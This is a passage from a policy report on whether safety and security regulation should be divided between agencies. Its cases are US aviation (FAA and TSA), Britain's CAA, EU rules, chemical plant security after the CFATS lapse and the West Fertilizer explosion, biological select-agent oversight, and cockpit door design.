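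The FAA also relied on the record of past incidents, and took a decade without a domestic hijacking as a sign that it had the problem under control. By Brown and Cox's argument, that record gave little information about what attackers would try next.

Some evidence suggests that security suffered from sharing an agency with safety. The 9/11 Commission found that Garvey and her deputy did not routinely review the daily intelligence, and that she was unaware of much of what her own unit knew about hijacking threats. Without a recent attack or a specific plot, the agency's leaders concentrated on operations and safety. According to a Commission staff statement (2004), an effort to write better rules for checkpoint screening had been under way for nearly five years at the time of the attacks. Garvey disputed part of this, saying in AVweb's *Garvey Defends FAA's 9/11 Performance* that she was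 "in the loop", that her staff sorted the daily material for her, and that the warnings mostly pointed overseas.

Other problems the Commission described would have faced any regulator. A separate security agency would not have seen the Phoenix warning either, unless the FBI had sent it. Airlines pressed hard to limit security costs, and a longtime FAA security official described their attitude to security rules as "decry, deny and delay". The official thought airlines understood that safety was in their own interest but had not recognized that security was too. Even a presidential commission on aviation safety and security, which had no agency to run, did not discuss suicide hijackings in its 1997 report.

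### A separate agency with a duty to consult

Congress passed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it three months to take over the FAA's security functions. The TSA would assess threats, write rules, inspect, enforce and also run the checkpoints. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, federal employees had to replace the existing screeners within a year at all but five airports, and two years later airports could ask to go back to contractors.

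At first the TSA belonged to the Department of Transportation, like the FAA. The 2001 law required it to work with the FAA on anything that might affect aviation safety or airline operations, and to give "great weight" to the timely views of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. A stronger rule covered airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly. If the FAA notified the TSA that a security action could harm airworthiness, the TSA could not take that action without the Secretary of Transportation's approval.

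This made sense when the secretary was in charge of both agencies. But Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the TSA moved there on 1 March 2003. The U.S. Code's *Transportation Security Administration* section still has the old wording, so the official who can overrule an FAA objection still oversees the FAA but no longer has authority over the TSA. The move gave the safety side the final decision on airworthiness, whether or not anyone intended it.

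Congress added a broader duty to consult at the same time. Under 6 U.S.C. 233, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the department's other officials must consult the head of the FAA before taking any action that "might affect" aviation safety, airline operations, airworthiness or the use of airspace. The department must also keep a liaison office for this purpose.

The two rules lead to different results. Suppose the TSA wants airlines to search every passenger a second time at the gate. It must consult the FAA because the searches would delay flights, but it can then go ahead even if the FAA objects. If the TSA instead wants airlines to fit a sensor to an aircraft's door frame, the FAA can block the measure on airworthiness grounds. Section 233 requires consultation but does not name anyone to settle a disagreement. Real measures can fall under either rule, as arguments over cockpit doors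 and the 2017 restrictions on large electronic devices in some cabins have shown.

Section 233 also does not require the FAA to consult the TSA before changing a safety rule in a way that could help an attacker. It is unclear whether the TSA must consult the FAA in an emergency. The TSA can issue an urgent security directive without public notice or the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The clause does not mention consulting the FAA, and officials in a hurry could read it either way. Such directives now lapse after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies them, a limit that was not in the 2001 version.

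### An agency that both regulates and screens

The separation is hard to judge by its results because Congress made two changes at once. It took security regulation away from the safety regulator and moved screening from private companies to the government. Any improvement in screening might have come from having a regulator responsible only for security, or from better trained and better paid screeners. If screening did not improve, one reason might be that the TSA writes the rules at most checkpoints, employs the people who follow them and checks how well they do.

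In the best-known results, reported in 2015, investigators posing as passengers smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 95 per cent of trials (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Officials confirmed to CNN that the investigators had succeeded in 67 of 70 trials (CNN, via WTVR, *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). One tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who patted him down still missed the fake explosive taped to his back (Fortune, 2015). The Department of Homeland Security reassigned the TSA's acting head.

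The testers worked for the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and were trying to defeat the system. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies to skilled attackers, and clumsy ones would presumably succeed less often. But the result did not depend on one team's methods. The inspector general told a House subcommittee that the agency was not surprised, because its own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

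A second round of tests in 2017 went somewhat better. The report is classified, but International Airport Review relayed a failure rate of about 80 per cent from an unnamed source who had spoken to ABC News. ABC News quoted its source as saying that performance had improved, though lawmakers still called it poor. The improvement has a larger effect on a plot that needs four people to get a weapon through separately. If their attempts are independent and each has a 95 per cent chance, all four succeed about 81 times in 100. At 80 per cent each, they all succeed about 41 times in 100. The attempts would not be independent if all four people had found the same flaw.

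In 2015, the TSA set up a process to deal with vulnerabilities that its tests uncovered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the TSA's covert testing in 2019. It found that the testing had improved, but that the process "has not yet resolved any identified security vulnerabilities", as quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*.

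CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, from March 2026, describes a November 2025 inspector general's report on serious weaknesses in checkpoint screening, based on another round of covert tests. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 people. None of them were TSA leaders, so the agency responsible for aviation security could not see the finding. Law and department policy required a response within 90 days. In early March the inspector general was still asking for one, and had seen no evidence for the former secretary's sworn statement that the agency had carried out all the recommendations.

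All of these tests concern the TSA as an operator. There is less evidence about its work as a regulator of airports and airlines, which is fairer to compare with the FAA's. The agency has more than 1,300 transportation security inspectors. In the 2024 financial year they found that 91.8 per cent of airlines operating from American airports complied with security standards, though that figure depends on how strictly they inspect. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in November on an audit of how the TSA enforces its rules for vetting airport workers. Auditors found that it had failed to enforce them at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them.

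The record does not show that the FAA would have done better. Before 2001, when the FAA regulated the checkpoints, screeners often missed even obvious test objects. But the later results show that having no other job is not enough to make an agency perform well.

### Cybersecurity after the split

When Congress divided aviation safety and security between the FAA and the TSA in 2001, it was thinking about hijackers and bombs. Aircraft have since come to depend on data links with the ground, so an attacker might interfere with a flight without going near an airport. No one has reported a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's electronics, but both agencies share responsibility for the risk. The FAA certifies aircraft, including their protection against hacking, and runs air traffic control. The TSA regulates the computer security of airports and airlines, as Cybersecurity Dive explained in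 July 2026.

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA and the TSA work together, including through a joint Aviation Cyber Initiative. The FAA had defined which of its offices does what, but the TSA was still relying on a 2018 plan that did not name the responsible offices or define the agency's role in overseeing the cybersecurity of airports and airlines. Some of the 11 companies and groups consulted were unsure what the TSA's role was, and one airline doubted that the TSA had the resources. In 2025, CSC 2.0, a policy group, had urged the two agencies to harmonise their cybersecurity rules.

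Although the FAA's plan was clearer, the agency had fully met only three of its seven objectives for protecting its own networks, and only one of the seven FAA bodies responsible could show that it had monitored progress as required. The Department of Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendation that the TSA define its roles. A joint regulator could also have left those roles undefined, but one agency head could have settled them. Two agencies have to compare their plans first, and one of the plans here was eight years old.

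### Britain moves its rule-writers and inspectors

Until 2014 the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulated aviation safety, airport charges and consumer protection in Britain, while the Department for Transport regulated security. Airports and airlines carried out the security checks themselves, and still do. The British experience is easier to interpret than the American one because the 2014 reform changed who regulated security but not who carried out the checks.

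The Civil Aviation Act 2012 allowed the government to move two groups of officials to the Civil Aviation Authority on 1 April 2014: those who draft the security rules and those who check compliance and enforce them. According to the Authority's *Aviation Security* (2024), the ministry still assesses threats, sets policy, represents Britain abroad and manages major security incidents. The minister also issues "directions", legally binding orders to airports and airlines.

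If intelligence suggests a new way of hiding explosives in luggage, the ministry assesses the threat and decides whether airports should respond. If they should, CAA staff draft a direction on what airports must do, and they can ask the CAA's safety staff whether the new measures would create a fire risk. The minister signs the direction. CAA inspectors then check that airports comply, sometimes by sending people with hidden test items, and report the results to the ministry.

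| Security function | United States before September 2001 | United States now | Britain since April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | FAA, using other agencies' intelligence | TSA, using other agencies' intelligence | Transport ministry |
| Rule-making | FAA | TSA, with a duty to consult the FAA | CAA drafts, the minister signs |
| Inspection and enforcement | FAA | TSA | CAA |
| Passenger screening | Airlines | TSA, or contractors at some airports | Airports and airlines |

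The government could divide the work this way because threat assessment had become a specialised service. The Department for Transport's *Transfer of aviation security regulation and compliance functions* (2012), an official estimate of the reform's costs and benefits, explained that aviation security rules had often grown quickly after attacks, and that central government had the knowledge to respond. By 2012 Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre was producing threat assessments for many industries. The people who wrote aviation rules no longer needed to work beside the people who read the intelligence, so they could work closer to the industry.

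One of the main motives for the transfer was to cut the government's deficit. Taxpayers paid for security regulation, while airlines and airports already paid for safety regulation through the CAA's charges and passed the cost on to passengers. The government calculated that the transfer would cost about £1.5 million, almost all of it to upgrade the CAA's computers to hold sensitive security information. The transferred work would cost an average of £4.8 million a year, or about £0.02 for each of 210 million passenger movements.

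The department estimated that the reform would cost £28.9 million over ten years and save taxpayers £24.6 million, after discounting, for a net present value of −£4.3 million. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the cost of moving and about £0.5 million a year for insurance that the ministry had not needed but the CAA would have to buy. The remaining costs would shift from taxpayers to passengers.

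The department expected other benefits that it did not include in the total. The CAA might inspect safety and security on one visit, and companies might combine jobs that dealt with each regulator separately. As an illustration, the department calculated that if 5 per cent of the 1,343 regulated organisations each saved one £40,000 post, the total saving would be £2.7 million a year. On the same assumptions, only about 19 organisations would have to save a post from the start for the reform to break even. The department's only evidence of how many would do so was what companies had suggested when it consulted them.

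The other option was a new security regulator, separate from both the ministry and the CAA. The department rejected it mainly because a small body would have to pay for its own managers, offices and charging system, and would offer no chance of joint inspections. The department pointed to Ofcom, the communications regulator, where merging five bodies had produced efficiency gains of around 13 per cent.

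These figures do not show whether flying would become more secure. The department stated that the policy aimed to change only who paid for security, not the level of security. It identified one risk to performance, that the CAA lacked enough security expertise, and promised to work with the CAA on the problem. The transfer initially provided much of that expertise, because it covered 84 posts, including 47 inspectors and seven senior inspectors. It would be harder for an organisation with mostly safety staff to replace those people when they retired.

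The department did not plan a formal evaluation of the transfer, and the spaces for a baseline and success criteria on the official form were empty. Instead of a full review, it proposed a "lessons learned exercise" in October 2014, six months after the transfer, and said that the CAA's inspection results would give it a continuing view. Six months is long enough to find problems with the computers, but too short to learn whether inspectors have become better or worse at finding weaknesses.

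The *Memorandum of Understanding in Respect of Aviation Security* (2016) set out how the ministry and the CAA would manage the boundary between their roles. It created a joint management board to review inspection results and a shared list of risks, meeting monthly unless its members chose otherwise. The ministry agreed to show threat information to named CAA staff with the right clearance. The CAA took charge of covert tests but could ask the ministry for volunteers to carry them out, which is sensible because airport staff soon learn to recognise inspectors. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either side can leave it with a month's notice.

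Ten years after the transfer, the CAA described almost the same division of work, so neither side seems to have found it bad enough to undo. That is weak evidence of success, and it does not show how much joint inspections saved. The clearest design lesson from Britain is that a government can merge rule-drafting and inspection across safety and security while keeping intelligence and the final legal decision with a minister, but it will then need a committee to connect the two sets of functions, much as it would with two regulators.

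### The European Union

The European Union divides responsibility for aviation safety and security among its own institutions and its member states. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs, drafts common safety rules for the European Commission to adopt, and checks how national authorities apply them. The Commission leads on security, with support from EASA. Regulation 300/2008 sets common basic standards, and the Commission adds detailed rules and sends its own inspectors to airports. Each country names an authority to coordinate its security work, and can impose stricter measures if it sees a greater threat. National governments still do most of the threat assessment, because they guard their intelligence closely.

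A 2018 regulation requires the Commission, EASA and the member states to cooperate on security, including cybersecurity, wherever it affects safety. EASA can give technical help, and it can use its safety powers when an urgent security problem calls for a change to an aircraft or its operation. This is useful when, for example, an attacker could exploit a weakness in an aircraft's software, because only the body that approved the design can judge whether the repair is itself safe.

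The European division has become most complicated in information security. The Part-IS rules, which took effect in stages between October 2025 and February 2026, require airlines, manufacturers, airports and others to manage computer risks that could affect flight safety. They are part of the safety system, so EASA or a national safety authority usually enforces them. Separate cybersecurity requirements have applied under the aviation security rules since the end of 2021. To limit duplication, an organisation that meets these security requirements doesn't have to meet most of the Part-IS ones separately. A country can also assign oversight of Part-IS to a body other than its aviation authority, such as one with more computer specialists, but it must then arrange for the two to coordinate.

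## Chemical plants and biological laboratories

In the United States, different agencies deal with accidents and with attacks at chemical plants, while the same inspectors check high-risk biological laboratories for both leaks and theft. Congress let the chemical security programme expire in July 2023 but left the accident rules in force.

### Who regulates a chemical plant

Two agencies regulate chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects people and the environment outside the site. After several major accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to make both agencies write rules for the most hazardous sites. Each agency lists the chemicals it covers and the quantity at which its rule applies. For example, a company with more than 10,000 pounds of anhydrous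 ammonia must send the EPA a plan that describes a worst-case release and the site's accident history, and must update it at least every five years.

Security regulation came later. After September 2001, the EPA considered using its Clean Air Act powers to require security measures, but the Bush administration decided against it. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security started a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran.

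The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) describes how the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) worked. The Department of Homeland Security listed 322 chemicals, drawing partly on the EPA's list, and considered whether someone could release, steal or sabotage each one. A site with more than the threshold quantity filed a form, and the department either placed it in one of four risk tiers or removed it from the programme. High-risk sites then had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan, which inspectors checked on site before the department approved it.

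The lists differed, for example, on ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. It can explode in a fire, and terrorists have made bombs from it, including the one that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Homeland Security therefore listed it, but the EPA did not. OSHA had had rules for storing it since 1971 but left it off the list of chemicals covered by the agency's stricter accident-prevention standard.

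### What stopped in July 2023

CFATS depended on a law that Congress had to renew every few years. In the summer of 2023 the House voted overwhelmingly to renew it, but the Senate did not act after Senator Rand Paul objected, and the authority expired on 28 July. According to the Press Herald, Paul argued that such rules favour big companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

After CFATS expired, CISA could no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or require them to follow their security plans. GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026, puts the number of high-risk sites at about 3,200, or 7 per cent of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. (CISA's notice on the day of the expiry said 3,300, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).) Congress had not restored the programme when GAO reported.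 Facilities under the maritime security law still have a security regulator, because CFATS never covered them.

The CFATS lapse stopped about 160 inspections a month, according to CISA figures in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). At that rate, the country had missed some 6,400 inspections by December 2026, or two for every high-risk site. Inspectors had found problems such as unmonitored intruder alarms and missing background checks. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reported that more than a third of inspections had found a security gap and that industry leaders wanted the programme back.

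CISA also stopped checking staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies can run ordinary background checks themselves, but they have no access to the list. Before the lapse, CISA was checking an average of 9,000 names a month. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. At those rates, CISA would have checked about 360,000 names and found about nine matches in the 40 months since the lapse.

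How much the nine matches matter depends on what would have happened without the vetting. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and the check misses anyone the government does not already suspect. But the vetting cost CISA only about $500,000 a year for some eight years, and it may also have discouraged some people from applying. Both CISA and the companies that GAO interviewed called the loss of vetting the most serious result of the lapse.

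GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting. Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and cost problems, and said that its existing help for companies, including a voluntary programme called ChemLock, was enough. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit, which reported that CISA had already stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments and that its active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year. The administration had also proposed abolishing ChemLock in its 2026 budget request, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), and gave the end of CFATS as a reason.

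The accident rules continued because they rest on permanent laws. A company with a large ammonia tank must still plan for a leak, but the federal programme no longer requires it to keep intruders away from the tank. Separation alone did not cause this gap, since a joint regulator could also lose its security powers if they came from a temporary law. But a joint regulator's inspectors would still visit for safety reasons and might notice a broken fence. The CFATS inspectors had no other legal duty at these sites, so it was easier to argue for cutting their jobs once the law had expired.

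CISA has not assessed how much more vulnerable the plants have become, and GAO could not assess this itself because the old inspection data are no longer in a form it could review. The companies also lost help that no rule had required CISA to provide. One told GAO about an illegal campfire that spread to its perimeter fence. Its CISA contact had brought together the police, the fire service, a hazardous-materials team and the railway next door, and the company said it would not have known whom to call. The fire was apparently an accident, so a security official who knew the site had helped the company with a safety problem.

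### What each agency knew about West

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the small town of West, Texas, and just under 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. Fifteen people died, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured. The blast came after classes had ended for the day and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, wrecked 142 houses, a nursing home, an apartment complex and two schools.

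Several public bodies had some responsibility for the site, but their records covered different parts of the danger.

| Body | What it knew | What it did not know or address |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | It had last inspected the site in 1985 and found violations involving ammonia, respirators and record-keeping | No evidence shows that it ever checked the ammonium nitrate |
| EPA | It had the company's 2011 accident plan for ammonia | The plan did not mention fire or explosion, and did not have to cover ammonium nitrate |
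| Homeland Security | It had no filing from the company | The site held up to 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, 60 times the reporting threshold |
| State and local authorities | Texas had an inventory form that listed ammonium nitrate, as Reuters reported after the explosion | No emergency plan dealt with a fire at the warehouse |

The company had broken the law by not filing with Homeland Security. The department could have found this out by comparing its records with the EPA's, because ammonia was on both agencies' lists and the company had reported its ammonia to the EPA. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate, thought a security visit might have led someone to notice how the company stored its fertiliser. The owners had usually fixed problems when regulators pointed them out.

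The division between agencies is only part of the explanation, though. OSHA's rule on ammonium nitrate already applied to the site, but its title was "Explosives and Blasting Agents", and many people in the fertiliser business did not realise it covered them. In 1997 their trade association had wrongly told the EPA that the rule did not apply to them. The board found no citations under the rule between 1999 and the explosion. A merged agency with the same confusing rule and as few inspections could also have missed the danger.

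### The coordination order

President Obama responded on 1 August 2013 with Executive Order 13650, "Improving Chemical Facility Safety and Security". The order set up a working group led by the heads of Homeland Security, the EPA and the Labor Department, which includes OSHA. The group had to improve information-sharing, coordinate with state and local officials, and modernise the rules.

The agencies coordinated best where they did not have to change a regulation. They issued joint advice on storing ammonium nitrate within a month. In December 2014 OSHA told its inspectors how the old rule applied to fertiliser sites and which kinds of business to look at. But the order did not change any agency's legal powers, and the EPA and OSHA did not add ammonium nitrate to their main accident-prevention lists.

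Texas Public Radio's *New Details Emerge About The Federal Fallout Of The 2013 Explosion* (2021) reports that eight years after the explosion, 13 of the Chemical Safety Board's 19 recommendations were still incomplete, and federal rules still allowed ammonium nitrate to be stored in wooden buildings without sprinklers. The reporter visited a hardware shop in Fairfield, Texas, that kept 25 to 30 tons of it in a wooden shed 278 feet from a hospital. The owner said nobody had told him he needed sprinklers, and he planned to install some after hearing of the board's advice. The reporter identified the site from other records because Texas officials refused to release details of such places.

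### Was the fire deliberate?

Investigators announced in May 2013 that they could not determine the cause of the fire or rule out arson, according to Texas Tribune's *Cause of Explosion in West Ruled Undetermined* (2013). Three years later the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), a law enforcement agency, ruled that someone had set it. ATF's agent in charge admitted not knowing the motive (Silver, 2016).

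ATF said it had tested and eliminated every viable accidental or natural cause. Critics object to this method, which fire investigators call "negative corpus", because ruling out known accidental causes is not evidence that a person lit the fire when an unknown one could still be responsible. ATF told Texas Public Radio that it did have proof of arson but could not discuss an open investigation. It had named no suspect by 2021 and was still advertising a reward of up to $50,000 ten years after the fire (ATF, 2023). Barab (2023), in *West Fertilizer*, called the finding unscientific.

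Jordan Barab was OSHA's second-in-command when ATF announced its finding, and had led OSHA's review of chemical safety after the explosion. He told Texas Public Radio that the White House had no warning of the announcement and that ATF refused to brief OSHA or the White House on its evidence. ATF declined to comment on whether it had refused.

The arson finding mattered for policy because the EPA had been strengthening its accident rule. The Trump administration later reversed much of that work. Barab said its main justification was that the Obama administration had not taken the finding into account, and that most of the improvements were therefore irrelevant to what had happened.

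Even if ATF was right, this is a weak argument. Concrete bins and sprinklers help against a fire whether someone set it or an electrical fault started it. Labelling the fire a crime made it look like a problem for the police, although most of the deaths resulted from how the company stored its fertiliser and from firefighters not knowing that they had to leave. Divided oversight makes this mistake more likely, because officials may ask which agency should handle an event before they ask what would have limited the damage.

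### One inspection for leaks and theft

Regulation of American biology also began with security but developed differently. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous microbes. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses them.

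The Federal Select Agent Program enforces these rules for roughly 60 microbes and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles those that endanger people, and the Department of Agriculture handles those that endanger animals or plants. A laboratory working with one that falls into both categories can register with either agency. The agencies therefore divide the work by the type of microbe, not by whether the harm is deliberate.

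To register, a laboratory needs biosafety, security and incident response plans. Inspectors visit before registration and usually at least once every three years after that. They may check the air filters and sterilising equipment, then ask who has keys to the freezer and whether its contents match the records. If a laboratory wants to change a door, the same agency can consider both whether airborne microbes could escape and whether a thief could get in.

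The FBI checks each person who wants access against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture then grants or refuses access. Approval lasts up to three years. Joint nuclear regulators similarly rely on other agencies for intelligence.

Database checks offer limited protection when the danger comes from a trusted employee. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had long researched anthrax for the army, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins died before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The government has since required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess staff's suitability before granting access and to monitor them for warning signs afterwards. A supervisor may notice a colleague's erratic behaviour, which could lead to an accident as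 well as an attack.

The programme can also stop a laboratory's work for safety or security reasons. In July 2019 the CDC suspended research on select agents at the army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because it had problems decontaminating its wastewater. Ivins, who was suspected of the attack that led Congress to expand the programme, had worked at the same institute.

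Joint inspectors still have to divide their time between safety and security. Laboratory staff and experts told GAO in a 2017 audit that inspectors spent many hours counting vials, which left less time for biosafety. Counting is also less useful for detecting theft of microbes than of nuclear material. Someone can take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the count, whereas stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the stock a kilogram short. GAO also criticised the programme for not being fully independent, since both agencies run laboratories that it regulates. The agencies had tried to reduce this conflict of interest by inspecting each other's laboratories.

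### What falls outside the programme

Scientists may do risky work on a microbe without registering if the microbe is not on the list. The list omits the virus that causes COVID-19, although it includes some laboratory-made combinations of that virus and the related SARS virus of 2003. It also omits the tuberculosis bacterium and most strains of influenza. An experiment may also make a mild microbe more dangerous before any list includes it.

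Funding conditions fill part of the gap. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, requires institutions that receive its grants to follow its guidelines on genetic engineering. The government's standard biosafety manual is only advisory. A privately funded laboratory that works with unlisted microbes may face few requirements beyond general workplace, waste and transport rules.

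One such laboratory in Reedley, California, went unnoticed until December 2022, when a city code enforcement officer saw a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice. The CDC later identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from labels and records but found no select agents. A congressional committee criticised the CDC for not testing the samples. The programme's combined inspections were of little use because they apply only to laboratories that register or that someone suspects of having a select agent.

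### The 2025 order

President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", on 5 May 2025. It deals mainly with "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that makes a microbe or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. It ended federal funding for such work in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the White House issued a new policy. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

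The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the rules for companies that make custom DNA, and 120 days to replace a 2024 policy on risky research that was due to take effect the day after the order was issued. The office missed both deadlines. The order also called for a strategy within 180 days on research that receives no federal funding, including proposals for any new laws the strategy would need. This was the most important part for places like Reedley, because a president can attach conditions to grants but needs legislation to regulate most private laboratories.

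The order first affected research through grants. In June 2025, the NIH told researchers to review their own projects for work that might meet the definition, and that summer it suspended dozens of studies, some on tuberculosis. Scientists complained that the definition was too vague to tell which experiments it covered. The order at first created more uncertainty than oversight because the government stopped the work before writing the policy that was supposed to settle this question.

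### Should biology have a single agency?

GAO recommended in 2009 that one body, not necessarily a regulator, regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, after finding that no agency knew how many there were or their combined risks. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, went further in Senate testimony in 2022 and called for an independent agency, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to oversee the riskiest research. Others have proposed a national biosafety and biosecurity agency with a wider role, which would cover public and private laboratories and collect accident reports.

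Ebright's main argument is that the regulator should be independent of the agencies that fund or perform research. The NIH pays for research and also helps decide whether it is too dangerous, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An independent agency would have less reason to approve a doubtful experiment. It could also apply the same requirements regardless of who pays for the work, keep a single register, and employ enough specialists to study accidents across many laboratories.

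Opponents of a new agency worry about delay and cost. Most microbiology is not very dangerous, and a vaccine developer might have to wait for permission from officials who gain nothing when research succeeds. The comparison with nuclear regulation is also imperfect, because reactors are few and hard to hide, whereas microbes occur in nature and thousands of laboratories handle them. A new agency would need staff from the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, and could weaken both while it recruited. It would still depend on the FBI for background checks.

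Senator Paul's Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create a narrower body, an independent board that could block federal funding for high-risk life-science research. The board would not run inspections, and privately funded laboratories could ignore it. Paul's objection had helped end chemical security inspections a year before the bill first appeared, so support for one kind of security regulator does not imply support for another.

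The end of CFATS shows that a regulator's powers can lapse. If a law gave a single biology agency only temporary powers, safety and security inspections could both stop on the day those powers expired. A permanent law would reduce that risk.

### Registration and the cost of gaps

The biology programme's advantage comes from controlling transfers as well as from joint inspection. A laboratory generally needs the programme's approval before it receives a select agent from another laboratory, so the sender has to know that the recipient is registered. By contrast, the West Fertilizer Company's suppliers could deliver ammonium nitrate even though the site had never filed with Homeland Security. Congress had tried to fix part of this problem in December 2007 with a law that called for registering buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, but the department never fully implemented it. If it had,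 a supplier might have discovered the missing filing without any merger of agencies.

Joint inspection helps more once a site is registered. At a registered laboratory, an inspector who comes to check a freezer lock can also report a broken steriliser. At West, an accident regulator had visited to look at ammonia, but the security regulator had no reason to visit because it did not know the site existed. A shared register would have given the agencies a chance to ask about the fertiliser before the fire. Nobody can say how many of the 15 people who died would have lived, since someone would still have had to act on the information.

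The whole biology system would be hard to copy in the chemical industry because the Select Agent Program oversees only roughly 230 organisations, while there are about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites and 45,000 chemical facilities in all. Matching the agencies' registers would cost much less than sending joint inspectors everywhere, and it would have shown that West was missing from one of the registers.

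## When a security measure makes accidents more likely, and the reverse

Shared registers and joint inspections help officials find hazards that one of them has missed. They help less when the remedy for one danger makes the other worse, as when a lock that keeps out thieves also keeps out firefighters. The people who write rules requiring such remedies often aren't trained to see the side effects, and those who do see them may have no power to change the rules. Safety measures can also weaken security. For example, an aircraft that broadcasts its position to avoid collisions also reveals that position to attackers.

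### Barriers and fire crews at nuclear plants

Many measures at a nuclear plant serve both safety and security. A containment building that holds in radioactive gas after an accident also shields the reactor from attackers. But the IAEA expert group of 2010 listed security measures that can make a plant less safe. Barriers that delay intruders can also delay staff responding to an emergency or people trying to get out. During an attack, guards may have to keep operators away from an area they need to reach to keep the reactor safe. A guard's firing position can also be a hazard if critical equipment lies in the line of fire.

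Electric locks show how hard it is to design around the conflict between safety and security. If a lock opens when the power fails, fire crews can get in, but so can an attacker who cuts the power. If it stays locked, neither can get in. A common compromise is a door that always opens from the inside but needs a key from the outside. This lets people escape but doesn't help a fire crew without the key.

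Suppose a plant has a fire behind a security door once in 50 years, and the delay at the door turns one such fire in 20 into a disaster. The door then causes one disaster in 1,000 years. Suppose also that it would stop one in four attacks that would otherwise cause a similar disaster. The door is worth having only if such attacks come more often than once in 250 years. Fire engineers can estimate how often the door would cause a disaster from records of fires and drills. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks, so the decision depends heavily on the threat assessment.

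The fire and security specialists in a joint regulator can directly compare the risk of fire with the risk of attack, and 10 CFR 73.58 requires American nuclear operators to check for conflicts between safety and security before they install a security door. But a joint regulator can still get the answer wrong, because its estimate of the risk of attack comes largely from other agencies and it may be unable to check that estimate.

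### Cockpit doors and Germanwings flight 9525

In January 2002 the FAA ordered American airlines to fit cockpit doors that could resist intruders and bullets, with a deadline of April 2003. ICAO made similar doors an international requirement for larger passenger aircraft from November 2003. Designers had to deal with side effects from the start. If a cockpit suddenly loses air pressure, for example, a strong door that holds back the cabin air can damage the aircraft's structure, so the doors need vents or latches that give way.

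The cockpit door's design also accounts for pilots who fall unconscious. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code, and the door unlocks after a short delay unless someone in the cockpit refuses. The person inside can override the code because a hijacker might force it out of a flight attendant.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend and would not open the door. The captain rang, called on the interphone, knocked and finally tried to break the door down. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

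The Germanwings crash had precedents. In 1999 EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic with 217 people on board after the relief first officer, alone in the cockpit, put it into a dive. American investigators blamed his actions, which Egypt disputed. The captain got back into the cockpit, but too late to save the aircraft. In November 2013, when reinforced doors were in use, the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked the co-pilot out and flew the plane into the ground in Namibia, killing 33. Within weeks, Mozambique's aviation authority described what had happened. This was 15 months before the Germanwings crash, but regulators elsewhere made no general change.

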